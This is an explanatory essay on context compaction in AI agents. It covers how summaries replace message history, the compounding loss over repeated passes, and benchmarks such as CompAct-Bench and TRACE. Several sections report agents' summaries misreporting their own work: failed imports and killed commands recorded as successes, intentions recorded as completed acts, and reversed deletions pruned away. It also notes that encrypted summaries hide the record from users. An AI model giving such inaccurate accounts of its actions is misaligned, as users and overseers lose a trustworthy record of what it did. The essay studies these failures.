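The scheme would work better if the agent also had to describe each action episode when closing it. A line such as "imported the March orders, 188 of 5,000 rows rejected" would take perhaps twenty tokens and could stay after the program removed the rest of the episode. The agent would still have to notice the failure and describe it correctly.

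## How compaction replaces the history with a summary

Unlike clearing, which leaves the agent its old commands, compaction leaves it only what a summary of the old messages mentions.

The sales agent from the earlier example imported the March orders at step 7 and had 188 of 5,000 rows rejected. If the harness compacts the history at step 50, the summary's only line about the import might be "March orders loaded into the database." If the user then asks at step 60 whether the import worked, the agent will have that line but no record of the rejected rows.

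### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who call the company's models directly, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. The server counts the input tokens and finds that they exceed the threshold, which is 150,000 by default.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server puts the summary into the response as a "compaction block".
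4. The model continues its response from the summary. On later requests, the server drops every message that came before the block.

At the token rate of the simulated login-fix session, an agent would reach this threshold after about 96 actions.

The agent's own model usually writes the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) calls this the standard design, although UK AISI's Inspect lets a developer choose a different model. The agent's model writes the summary when its context is longest, and models tend to overlook more in long contexts. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* warns that for this reason the model is "at its least intelligent point when compacting". The model can therefore leave an action out of the summary in step 2, while the full record is still in its context.

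Later compactions build on earlier ones. Number them t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let M_t be the summary that compaction t produces. From here on, let H_t stand only for the stretch of history since the previous compaction, rather than the whole history. Then

M_t = C(M_{t−1}, H_t), with M_0 empty

where C is the summarizing step. In Min and Chen's fuller version, C also reads the fixed instructions P, which include the task, and the most recent turns R_t. After the compaction, the agent's context consists of P, M_t and R_t. The recent turns stay word for word this time, but the next compaction can summarize them along with everything that followed.

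Written out, the third summary is

M_3 = C(C(C(M_0, H_1), H_2), H_3)

The March import happened before the first compaction. If the first summary leaves out the rejected rows, the second compaction can't recover them, because it works only from that summary and the history added since, and neither contains them. The same is true of every later compaction. A later summary could mention the rows only if the model guessed, and a guess might put a false entry in the record. Summarizing the full transcript each time would give every action another chance to be included, but the transcript would soon be too long for the context window.

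The agent can still recover the missing fact if it counts the rows in the database, the user mentions them, or the harness has saved the old messages where the agent can look them up. Otherwise the loss is permanent. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of methods for shrinking what a model has to remember, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) trace many failures to methods that both decide what to keep before anyone has asked the question and can't undo the decision. Both properties apply here, since users tend to ask "What did you do?" at the end of a session, after all the compactions.

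The easiest time to catch an omission is before the old messages leave the context. Vaughan's *Context Compaction Showdown*, a third-party comparison of coding agents, reports that Google's Gemini CLI makes a second model call to check each summary for completeness. Min and Chen describe a narrower check in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, which looks for the required headings, exact identifiers such as file paths, and the user's current request. A summary that left out the 188 rejected rows could pass this check. If a summary fails twice, OpenClaw cancels the compaction and keeps the history.

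### How current products differ

The table compares three products for which the trigger, the kept text and the form of the result are all documented. The OpenClaw row is based on Min and Chen's description.

| Product | When it compacts | What stays word for word | What the prompt asks for | Readable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interface, automatic mode | At 150,000 tokens by default, with a minimum setting of 50,000 | Nothing, unless the developer puts recent turns back | The state, next steps, learnings and anything else helpful | Yes |
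| OpenAI's interface, automatic mode | At a threshold the developer sets | Possibly some earlier items | Not published | No, encrypted |
| OpenClaw | When the history exceeds a token budget | A configurable number of the first and latest messages | Decisions, open to-dos, rules, pending requests and exact identifiers | Yes |

Coding agents often compact later than Anthropic's default. Claude Code has a 1-million-token window and compacts when the session nears that limit or when the user requests it with a command. Inspect compacts at 90% of the window by default. Vaughan reports that most of the coding agents he compares also compact near 90%, though Gemini CLI does so at about 50% and OpenCode at 96–99%. These figures are second-hand and date from April 2026, so the settings may have changed.

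An early threshold means more compactions in a session of the same length, so there are more summaries that could omit an old action. But each summary covers fewer actions, and the model writes it from a shorter context. It is unclear which effect matters more for the record of actions.

Developers can also time compaction to fit the work. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a mode in which the developer's code requests each summary and can keep the latest turns word for word. Its example is an agent that handles support tickets and compacts after every few tickets. Unlike automatic compaction, which can happen at any point, this at least avoids a summary in the middle of a ticket, when the agent may have changed something but not yet checked the result.

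OpenAI says the compacted context can include items from the old one. In an example from Vercel, which offers OpenAI's models through its own service, the compacted context keeps a user message word for word next to the encrypted block. This preserves the user's instructions, as some truncation does, but any record of the agent's older actions depends on what is in the block.

Neither the user nor the developer can read that block. OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted block for Grok models. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's Codex uses encrypted blocks with some models and text summaries with others. Someone with a text summary can compare it with the action log and notice if it leaves out a deletion. If the summary is encrypted, they would have to question the model and infer from its answers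 what the block contains.

### How often coding sessions compact

Most coding sessions are never compacted. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, from the University of Washington, analyzes a public collection of 8,058 sessions with Claude and Codex and reports at least one compaction in 8.8% of them.

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
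| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Mean number of compactions in those sessions | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 99th percentile in those sessions | 12 | 37 |

TraceLab infers a compaction when the context shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens from near its peak and doesn't quickly grow back. This method misses smaller compactions and doesn't show whether the harness replaced old messages with a summary or simply dropped them. TraceLab also doesn't establish why Codex sessions compact more often. Different window sizes could explain part of it, as could users giving the two agents different kinds of work.

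Sessions with compactions are rare, but they are probably among the longest in the collection, so they contain more than 8.8% of the agents' actions. Users also depend most on a report in these sessions, because few people will read several hundred tool calls.

About 79% of the compactions came right after a tool result, in the middle of the agent's work, so the user may not have been watching when a summary replaced the history.

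### The arithmetic of repeated summaries

Even a fairly reliable summarizer loses a lot over many passes. Suppose each compaction keeps the record of any given action with probability p, independently of the other passes. An action that has been through k compactions is then still on record with probability

p^k

With p = 0.9, this gives 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 after five passes and 0.9^15 ≈ 0.21 after fifteen.

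Only the actions in the first segment go through every compaction, though. If a session has n compactions and its actions are spread evenly over the n compacted segments, the share still on record after the last one is

(p + p² + ... + p^n) / n = p(1 − p^n) / (n(1 − p))

For five segments this comes to (0.90 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59) / 5, or about 74%. The table gives other cases, including TraceLab's 99th percentiles of 12 and 37 compactions.

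| Compactions | Actions in the first segment still on record | Actions in all compacted segments still on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 74% |
| 12 | 28% | 54% |
| 15 | 21% | 48% |
| 37 | 2% | 24% |

Anything the agent did after the last compaction is still in its context, so the share for the whole session is somewhat higher.

The value 0.9 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With p = 0.99, an action from the first segment would survive 37 compactions 69% of the time instead of 2%. Colaco and Lahjouji write that the loss from repeated compaction is "almost never" measured, so there is little basis for choosing a value.

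Independence is an idealization too, because summaries tend to keep what looks important. Suppose half of the actions look important and always stay on record, while each of the others survives a pass with probability 0.8. The average survival rate for one pass is still 0.9. After five passes, 66% of the first segment's actions are on record instead of 59%, and after fifteen, 52% instead of 21%. But all the losses fall on the actions that looked unimportant, and after fifteen passes 96% of those are gone. If the agent misjudged an action as unimportant and the user would want to hear about it, the record of it is probably lost by then.

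Min and Chen's data also suggest that entries that survive one pass are more likely to survive the next. They ran OpenClaw's summarizer on 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each, and tracked the entries under "Decisions" and "Open TODOs" across successive summaries. Among entries with a source in a tool output or an earlier summary, 22.6% were still there one summary later, 14.4% after two, 10.1% after three and 6.6% after four. Each pass after the first kept roughly two thirds of the remaining entries. If every pass had kept only 22.6%, about 0.3% would have been left after four.

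These percentages are far below 0.9, but they aren't estimates of p. Min and Chen counted an entry as lost unless its wording stayed almost the same. Some entries should also disappear, such as finished to-dos in a list of open ones. And Min and Chen set the compaction threshold at only 4,096 tokens so that each short task would trigger compaction. The entries that lasted may have done so only because their wording didn't need to change.

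The probability of survival might also fall as a session goes on, because the summary has a length limit, which is 16,000 characters in OpenClaw. At the login-fix rate, a window of 200,000 tokens holds about 130 actions, so the first summary has room for about 120 characters per action, enough for "imported March orders, 188 of 5,000 rows rejected". The fifth summary would have to cover about 650 actions at 25 characters each, and the thirty-seventh would have about three characters per action. These figures assume that the summary contains nothing else, such as the plan or the user's rules. A summarizer with a fixed length limit eventually has to merge actions or drop them, however good the model is.

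### Prompts written for continuing the task

A summary can satisfy its prompt even if it leaves out finished work. In Anthropic's default prompt, the stated purpose of the summary is to let the model "continue to make progress towards solving the task". Inspect's prompt specifies an overview of the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps. Codex CLI's prompt includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)".

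Min and Chen collected 29 such prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. Of these, 23 included a request for the observed state and results, 18 for decisions and 17 for the remaining work. Min and Chen didn't count requests for a list of the agent's actions, so some of the 29 may include one, but none of the prompts described here includes a request for a complete list.

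An agent can continue its task without a record of many things it did. Three kinds of action are especially easy to leave out.

- **Finished steps.** Once the agent has deleted the file of saved sessions and the tests pass, the next step doesn't depend on the deletion. A summary may include it under "test setup fixed" or leave it out.
- **Failed attempts.** If the agent tried to change a production database and got an error, the attempt has no visible effect on the current state. A prompt that asks for "learnings" gives failures some protection, but mainly those that would help the agent avoid repeating a mistake.
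- **Reversed steps.** If the agent switched off a security check for an hour and then switched it back on, the current settings are the same as before. A summary of the current state can be accurate without mentioning the hour in between.

A user might well want to know in each case, but the prompt gives the summarizing model no particular indication of this, because it describes a reader who will continue the work.

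When there is an earlier summary, OpenClaw's prompt tells the model to "Prune stale, duplicate, or superseded details" rather than copy the old summary word for word. This keeps the summary short and the plan up to date, but a deletion that the agent later reversed is arguably a superseded detail, so the model could prune it. The prompt also has a heading for exact identifiers, which made up 54% of the entries in Min and Chen's tests. The path of a deleted file could therefore stay in the summary for a long time with nothing next to it about the deletion.

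A summary can leave out what the agent needs for the user's next request. In an example Anthropic gives from Claude Code, a long debugging session is automatically compacted, and the user then asks the agent to fix "that other warning" in a different file. The summary may not include the warning, because the session was about something else. Anthropic says such bad summaries happen because the model can't predict where the work will go next.

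Users and developers can ask for a different summary. In Claude Code, a user can add an instruction to the compact command, such as what to focus on. In Anthropic's interface, a developer can supply a new prompt and use it to request every deletion, sent message and failed command. The new prompt replaces the default entirely, so the developer also has to request the state and next steps, or the agent may lose its place.

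Vaughan reports a small test of this idea by another writer. Before compaction, the agent received a checklist that included modified files, error states and test results. The average summary grew by 49%, from 1,643 to 2,455 tokens, at an extra cost of about one cent. That figure measures length, although Vaughan calls it an improvement in quality. The result suggests that a model will write more if the prompt asks for more. To find out whether the additions were correct and complete, someone would have to compare the summaries with the action log.

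### Training models to write better summaries

Developers can also train a model to compact well, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe the usual approach as maximizing

J_task = average of R, where R = 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if not

Training applies the same reward, R, to the agent's actions and to every summary it wrote. If an agent deletes a file, omits the deletion from its summary and then passes the tests, training reinforces the summary despite the omission. An equally successful agent that recorded the deletion would get no extra reward.

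Jiang and colleagues object to this approach for a different reason. A session may contain several summaries and many later actions, so one score at the end gives little information about which summary helped. They add a second term:

J_total = J_task − λ × (average of D)

D measures how much the summary changes the agent's behavior. After a compaction, the agent works from the summary. For every token it writes, the training program also computes the probability the same model would have given each possible token with the original context instead of the summary. D adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities until the next compaction or the end of the task. A summary scores well if the agent acts as it would have without compaction. The weight λ was 0.1 for research questions and 0.03 for coding.

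They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and at most three compactions per task. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Reward | Research questions answered | Summary length | Coding issues solved | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 58.2% | 1,146 tokens | 46.8% | 966 tokens |
| Task success and preserved behavior | 62.8% | 709 tokens | 51.1% | 1,003 tokens |

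The agent did better on the research questions, and its summaries were about 40% shorter. The shorter summaries may not have caused the improvement, because the second term also trains the agent's actions after compaction. Still, a summary evidently doesn't have to be longer to support better work.

The second term counts only facts that affect the agent's behavior before the next compaction, so it does not necessarily favor a complete record. If a deletion matters only for the final report, the first of three summaries could omit it without noticeably increasing D.

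Later compactions wouldn't reveal the loss either. At the second compaction, the "original context" used for comparison begins with the first summary. If that summary left out the deletion, the deletion is missing from the agent's context with or without the second compaction, so D shows no difference. Jiang and colleagues confirm that differences after a later compaction don't count against an earlier summary.

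The tasks gave the agent little reason to keep such a record, because the reward depended on whether it produced a correct short answer for a research task or a correct patch for a coding task. A developer who wanted complete records could also ask the agent to list everything it changed at the end of each run, and score the list against the action log.

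## Actions that summaries leave out

Researchers can test directly for what compaction loses by asking the agent what it did or by comparing its summary with the full history. For example, they could ask the sales agent after compaction how many March orders the database rejected. They can also test indirectly, by letting the agent continue and checking whether it imports the orders again or gets the sales figures wrong. Most of the evidence comes from indirect tests, which miss any omission that doesn't affect the remaining work.

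### Asking the agent which files it changed

Factory, which sells a coding agent, compared its own compaction method with those of Anthropic and OpenAI in *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025). The test used 36,611 messages from real software projects, taken from users who had agreed to take part. At hundreds of points in these sessions, each method compacted the history so far, and an agent then answered four questions using the compacted version. The questions covered a specific fact, such as the original error message; the files the agent had modified; the next step; and the reasoning behind an earlier decision. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six criteria without being told which method had produced them.

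| | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens removed | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Average of all six criteria | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |
| Accuracy of technical details | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| "Artifact trail" | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |

The artifact trail is the agent's knowledge of which files it created, modified or examined. Every method scored lower on this than on the other five measures. A score of 3 means roughly that the agent knows most of the files.

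Factory ran the test itself and came first, so its lead over the other two deserves some suspicion. The low artifact scores are more credible, since Factory had no reason to make its own product look bad. All three methods may have changed since December 2025.

It is harder to tell how much of the low score comes from forgotten actions. The criterion also covers function names and error messages, which aren't actions. The grader seems to have applied it to answers that had no reason to list files, such as answers about the next step. Answers to the file question scored higher, at 3.6 for Factory's method and 2.8 for OpenAI's. There are also no scores for an agent with the full history, so some of the errors might have happened without compaction. In AMA-Bench, described earlier, a model with the whole record in its context still got 28% of the questions wrong.

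*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent ten facts and checked for them in each summary over many compactions. Without a separate memory store, only 2 of 108 summaries contained all ten. In both cases, one of the agent's own searches had just accidentally brought the facts back into its context, and they were gone again one summary later. With a store that put the facts back into the context, 53 of 138 summaries contained all ten. The test tracked facts rather than actions, but a record of an action would have to survive the same process.

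### Finishing a task from a summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed indirect test, *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for a hard-to-find answer, 96 software issues and 25 office tasks. For each task, they took one successful run and stopped it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. One of twelve models then compacted the history into a summary about 10% as long. The agent continued from that summary, with any files as it had left them.

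If the original run took T actions and the compaction came after action b, the agent had

T − b

actions left to finish. For a run of 40 actions compacted halfway, that is 20 more. The agent itself stayed the same whichever model wrote the summary (Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding), and it made three attempts from each summary.

Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries directly with the history. GPT-5.6-Sol read each history and listed the information needed to continue the task, about 28 items per task. It then checked every summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. On average, each summary left out about seven items and got one or two wrong.

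Even one compaction loses a quarter of what the agent needs, at least when the summary is this short. The loss is probably larger for a complete record of actions, because the list contains only information that matters for the rest of the task. It would omit a deletion that no later step depends on. A model made these judgments, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It finished the most, 68.5%, with summaries by Claude Opus 5 and the fewest, 46.0%, with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The gap between these two is too large to be due to chance, but many of the models in between have scores too close to rank.

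The drop from 100% to 56.7% is an upper bound on the harm from compaction. An agent's runs vary in length, so even with its full history it would sometimes need more than the T − b actions allowed. Chen and colleagues didn't test the agent with its full history under the same limit, so the tight limit may explain some of the failures. Comparisons between summaries are more reliable because the agent had the same limit with each one.

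### Why late compaction hurts search but not coding

The timing of compaction had opposite effects on search and coding. The table shows the share of tasks finished, averaged over the twelve models where there was a summary.

| What the agent had after the stop | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, with no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
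| Coding, with a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding, with no summary but the files as it left them | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with no summary and the original files | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

A search agent leaves no record of its work on the web, so its candidates, dead ends and half-checked clues exist only in its context, where they accumulate during the run. The average history to compact grew from 8,200 tokens at the 25% point to 29,300 at the 75% point, when the agent also had fewer actions left to redo anything missing from the summary.

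A coding agent saves much of its progress in files. By the 75% point, it had edited files in 88% of the tasks, and those edits stayed on disk regardless of what the summary left out. Chen and colleagues found that the agent finished 86.9% of coding tasks if it had edited at least one file before the compaction, and 53.0% if it hadn't, though tasks with early edits may have been easier. The no-summary rows in the table also support the explanation that saved edits helped the agent finish. At the 75% point, the agent's earlier edits alone raised its success rate from 15.6% to 71.9%.

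As in the masking experiments, coding success is a poor measure of whether an agent remembers its actions. An agent with no record of the first three quarters of its session still finished 72% of the tasks, only about 14 percentage points less than with a summary. If the user had asked what it did during that part of the session, it could only have inferred the answer from the files.

Within each type of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success. In one search, the agent had taken 145 steps and gathered about 700,000 characters, mostly useless search results, but it still succeeded from eleven of the twelve summaries. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary identified the right article among results the agent had never opened, and the agent then finished in 3 actions, where the original run had needed 49.

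### Repeated work and premature answers

The agent ran out of actions in 91.6% of failed attempts in search, 92.0% in coding and 97.7% in office work. In the rest, it stopped early with a wrong or incomplete result.

Running out of actions often coincided with repeated work. According to Chen and colleagues, the agent redid something it had already finished in 54.8% of the failed attempts where this was possible. The rate was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary had omitted an important fact, and 13.8 points higher when it had misreported or lost the state of the work. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often an omission causes a failure.

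For example, in one of the searches, the agent had to name a yacht that a seabird attacked in New Zealand in 2014. After seven actions, the right name, "Seeker 1", had appeared twice in its results, but on a spam page. The agent had reasonably noted that such pages were unreliable, so nine of the twelve summaries left the name out and the other three treated it as spam. The agent spent its three remaining actions on the same kinds of general search as before, and every attempt failed.

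Stopping early was more often linked to summaries that changed how certain a finding was. In another search, the agent had to find a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Its last search before the compaction turned up Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits except that "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent didn't accept this answer and continued for another 31 actions. But one summary listed the school under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent working from it submitted a wrong answer after two actions. Ten of the twelve summaries led mostly to early wrong answers.

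All twelve summaries of that search also listed a requirement that isn't in the question: that the school be in a gold-rush town. The agent had typed "gold rush" into its own searches as a guess, and the summaries recorded it as part of the task instead of as something the agent had tried.

Even an accurate summary can lead to an early wrong answer. In a search for a physical therapist who had spoken at a particular conference, the summaries recorded the facts correctly. With 140 actions left, the agent found a plausible group of three researchers. When it continued from eleven of the twelve summaries, it mostly chose one of the three without confirming that the person had spoken at the conference. In the original run, it had looked up the list of speakers and found none of the three on it. A summary can therefore list everything the agent found without making it check the next answer as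 carefully as it did in the original run.

### Replaying the same moment with and without the summary

Whether the agent finishes the task is a crude test of a single summary, since many other things can go wrong before the end. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, instead examined the first few actions after each compaction. Their method is part of a system called TRACE. It restores the agent's surroundings to the moment of the compaction and runs the agent from there several times with the old context and several times with the summary. It then computes

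added burden = B_summary − B_history

where B is the average number of actions that fail with an error or repeat an earlier call exactly. The runs with the old context are a control, because an agent sometimes makes mistakes or repeats itself without any compaction.

They ran 4,640 such replays at 590 compactions in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. With the summary, the agent's first action caused an error 10.8 percentage points more often. Exact repeats rose by only about 3 points at the first action and by more at the second. Apparently, the agent ran into an error first and then repeated an earlier action to get the information it was missing.

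*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes one of these compactions. The agent was working through payment requests in Venmo and had loaded the first page. In all ten replays, five with the full history and five with the summary, it asked for the second page, which was empty. With the full history, it made no errors or repeated calls in its first three actions. With the summary, in four replays it then tried to use variables that the summary described but that weren't defined, got an error, and loaded the first page again. In the fifth, it reread a list of the app's functions. On average, the summary added 1.8 errors or repeated calls to the first three actions.

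That was an unusually bad case. The average over all 590 compactions was 0.35 extra failed or repeated actions among the first three actions after compaction. The figure was above zero for 344 compactions (58%), although some of those results are probably due to chance because there were only three to five replays on each side. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests with MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, where most compactions did mild harm and a few caused most of the severe damage.

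Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a harness could tell from the agent's recent behavior that a compaction was about to hurt, and so postpone it. The best simple rule avoided 21% of the harmful compactions while still allowing 84% of all compactions. Blocking the same number at random would have avoided 16%. They call their result "modest", referring to how well the rule predicted harm rather than how large the harm was. So a harness can't easily choose a safe moment to compact, at least from the information they had.

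They also found that an agent's first compaction did more harm than later ones. This may be partly because the control at a later compaction starts from the previous summary, as in RECAP, the training method described earlier, so anything already missing from that summary doesn't count as a loss.

The replays can't show why the agent went wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the summary might have left something out, described it wrongly, or included it in a form that the agent failed to use. Exact repeats are also an imperfect measure of forgetting, because looking up the same page twice counts the same as making the same payment twice. The agent's context window was only 4,096 tokens, far smaller than those in real products.

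In another of their tests, the agent with a summary often failed to stop when the task was finished. They took the last decision of each run and sampled the agent's next action ten times with different contexts. Under the tightest limit, the agent ended the task 66.6% of the time with its full history, 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest messages, and 44.6% with a summary. Recent steps kept word for word may show more clearly than a summary that the work is complete.

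Min and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost to compaction by improving the compaction prompt. They used the replays to pick out good and bad summaries, then had a model rewrite the prompt based on them. On 168 test tasks, accuracy rose from 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt to 77.1% with the new one; without compaction, it was 85.7%. With a second model, Kimi K2.7-Code, the same new prompt raised accuracy from 46.1% to 84.5%, about the level without compaction. So a good part of the loss comes from how the summary is written, not from its length. But like RECAP, this method rewards summaries for helping the agent continue, not for listing its past actions.

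### Data agents that check the same value again

An agent may repeat more actions after compaction even when it hasn't lost their results. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions about data in files, databases, documents and the web. Their form of compaction rewrites a short memory after every step, with the goal, the finished work, the computed values with their evidence, and the open items.

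Every kind of agent repeated more actions with this memory than with the full history. The most extreme case was GPT-5.5, which otherwise tended to answer too quickly. On one set of business questions, 42% of its runs reached 100 or more model calls with compaction, while none did without it, and the cost was eight times as high. One question asked which stock exchange had the highest average market value among mining firms. GPT-5.5 normally answered it in five to seven calls. With compaction, it had the same answer in its memory by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions checking it.

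For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 combined, 81% of the repeated actions were checks of a value that was still in the agent's memory. Sourati and colleagues attribute this to a model that distrusts its result. Another possible reason is that the memory keeps the value but not the number of times the agent has checked it. A successful check doesn't change anything the memory has to contain, so the agent might see almost the same text after the tenth check as after the first.

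The effect on accuracy was small, at most two percentage points for any group of models. The two models most likely to give up, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, lost 8 points on short tasks. They did better on the longest tasks, where they gave up less often with the short memory. So although compaction can push weak agents into loops, it can also help an agent that would otherwise struggle with a long history.

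### Which actions summaries lose most

These tests weren't designed to compare kinds of action, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

The evidence is best for omitted reads. Factory's artifact criterion includes the files an agent examined, and the repeated calls in TRACE include information the agent had already looked up. Chen and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent had found the cause of a bug and read a helper function needed for the fix, but it hadn't edited anything yet. Eight summaries named the function, and the agent fixed the bug from four of them. Four other summaries left the function out, and the agent failed from all four. In one of those cases, it spent four of its eight remaining actions finding and rereading the code. For a user's report, though, a forgotten read is usually the least serious omission.

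The evidence on rejected options is mixed. In one search, the agent found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors instead of the required seven, so it rejected the article. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch, but eight omitted the decision to reject the article and left open whether it might still be right. The agent used up all 39 remaining actions when it continued from five of those eight. It succeeded from all four of the other summaries, which didn't suggest checking the article again. But such cases seem to be uncommon. Chen and colleagues found a dropped or reopened decision in only 3.6% of the attempts that ran out of actions and in none of those that ended early.

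Compaction prompts mostly focus on the current state, so summaries probably often leave out failed attempts. No figure here counts those attempts separately. In 76.3% of the failed continuations in CompAct-Bench, the agent repeated a lookup without a new reason, but that includes lookups that had worked the first time. TRACE would count a second try at a blocked command as both a repeat and an error, but it wouldn't count a blocked command that the agent tried only once, even though the user might want to know about that attempt.

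The claim that summaries leave out small edits is also an inference. The artifact scores don't separate a one-line change from a new file, and the coding tasks can't reveal a forgotten edit if the tests still pass. A short summary would probably reduce a changed timeout setting to "updated configuration" or omit it. The agent could then finish the task with the new setting in place but without the information in its context to report the change.

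## Actions that summaries misstate

Compaction can also add something false to the agent's record. The sales agent's summary line "March orders loaded into the database" leaves out the 188 rejected rows and implies there were none.

Such misstatements seem to be much rarer than omissions. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of the compaction failures in its coding and search tests to omissions alone. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used a model to compare summaries from 44 real coding sessions with 269 constraints that users had set beforehand. The summaries lost about 50 of the constraints but contradicted only three of those. Constraints are instructions rather than actions, so this comparison is indirect evidence about how summaries record actions.

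A single misstatement may do more harm than a single omission, though, because an agent that reads "March orders loaded" in its summary has little reason to check the database.

### Four kinds of misstatement

The table gives an invented example of each kind from the sales agent's session.

| Error | What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt recorded as a success | The agent runs the import, and the database rejects 188 of 5,000 rows. | "March orders loaded into the database" |
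| An intention recorded as an act | The agent writes "I'll email the regional managers about the missing rows once the totals are final" and never does. | "Regional managers notified of missing rows" |
| A guess recorded as an observation | The agent sees "invalid date" and supposes that day and month are swapped, without opening the rows. | "Rejected rows have day and month swapped" |
| A narrow change recorded as a general one | The agent corrects the date format in `march.csv`. | "Date format corrected in the order files" |

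In each case, the summary omits a few words needed to describe the history accurately, such as "tried", "will", "probably" or "only in this file". Many of these errors may arise because a model that has to shorten a text to a tenth of its length can drop such words and still produce a clear sentence.

The errors lead to different mistakes later. Nobody tells the regional managers about the missing rows, because the agent reports that they already know. The agent may try to repair the rejected dates by swapping day and month, when the rows contain impossible dates like 31 February. It may import the April file without checking the dates. An agent can also stop work too early when a summary presents tentative evidence as a conclusion, as Chen and colleagues found in CompAct-Bench.

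Chen, Pan and colleagues give a real example of a narrow change that became a general one. The task was to fix a bug by removing calls to a function from `a.py` while keeping the calls in `b.py`. The agent had finished with `a.py` when the harness compacted the history. The summary misstated the task as an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere", so the agent removed the calls in `b.py` too, and the tests failed.

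Limits on a change may be especially easy to lose. In the 44 coding sessions, the summaries lost 37% of the constraints that excluded something from the work, but only 6% of those that described a feature to build.

Some misstatements fit none of the four kinds and are simply a wrong name or number. In another example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, a search agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent searched for the wrong person and never recovered. Hudson was a seventeenth-century court entertainer said to have been about that height as a boy, so the summarizing model may have taken the name from its training.

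### A killed command recorded as a success

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, documents attempts that Claude Code's summaries recorded as successes. Vaughan gives a fuller account of the case in a blog post that is also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*. The events ran as follows:

1. The agent ran a long script, which printed lines about its progress.
2. The command timed out, and the system killed it before it had saved the results. It ended with exit code 143, which by convention means that the program received a signal to terminate.
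3. The harness compacted the session. The summary recorded the printed results as confirmed and didn't treat the exit code as a reason for doubt.
4. A later session started from the summary and accepted the claim without checking it. In one instance, the summary came from a session with Claude Opus 4.7 and the later session used Opus 4.6.

In Vaughan's example, the summary listed two iterations, A1 and A2, as successfully completed, but the script's output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, which a server sends when it rejects a request as invalid. Vaughan adds that a false claim like this can spread to chat interfaces and automated programs that reuse the summary.

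Tamba says the error comes from confusing what the agent observed with what the script *persisted*, or wrote to storage where it can be checked later. Tamba compares this to confusing a reading displayed on a laboratory instrument with one saved in the data logger. A printed line such as "A1 done" is good evidence that the script reached that print statement. But many programs hold their results in memory and write them all at the end, so killing one before it finishes can leave a screen full of results and an empty file.

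The same could happen with the March import. Many databases can run an import as a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the system killed such an import at row 4,000, the agent would have seen thousands of rows processed, but the table would contain none of them.

The mistake was to call the results confirmed. Vaughan points out that the agent didn't make them up, since the lines were on the screen. The word "fabricate" in Tamba's subtitle fairly describes the summary's claim but could wrongly suggest that the model invented the output. The exit code was available before compaction, so a harness could catch this error automatically. Vaughan suggests a small program for Codex that replaces the output of any killed command with a warning before the model reads it. The program wouldn't catch a script that fails to save its results but exits normally.

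Tamba found four instances, all in one workflow over 48 hours, and does not claim an error rate. Estimating one would also require counting the killed commands that summaries described correctly. Compaction may not have been the only cause, because agents sometimes falsely claim success even when they can see the full record.

### Why the agent can't see the error

After compaction, an entry that came from a tool result looks the same as one the summarizing model inferred. "188 rows rejected" and "rejected rows have day and month swapped" might appear next to each other in a summary. The wording doesn't show that the number came from the database and the explanation was a guess.

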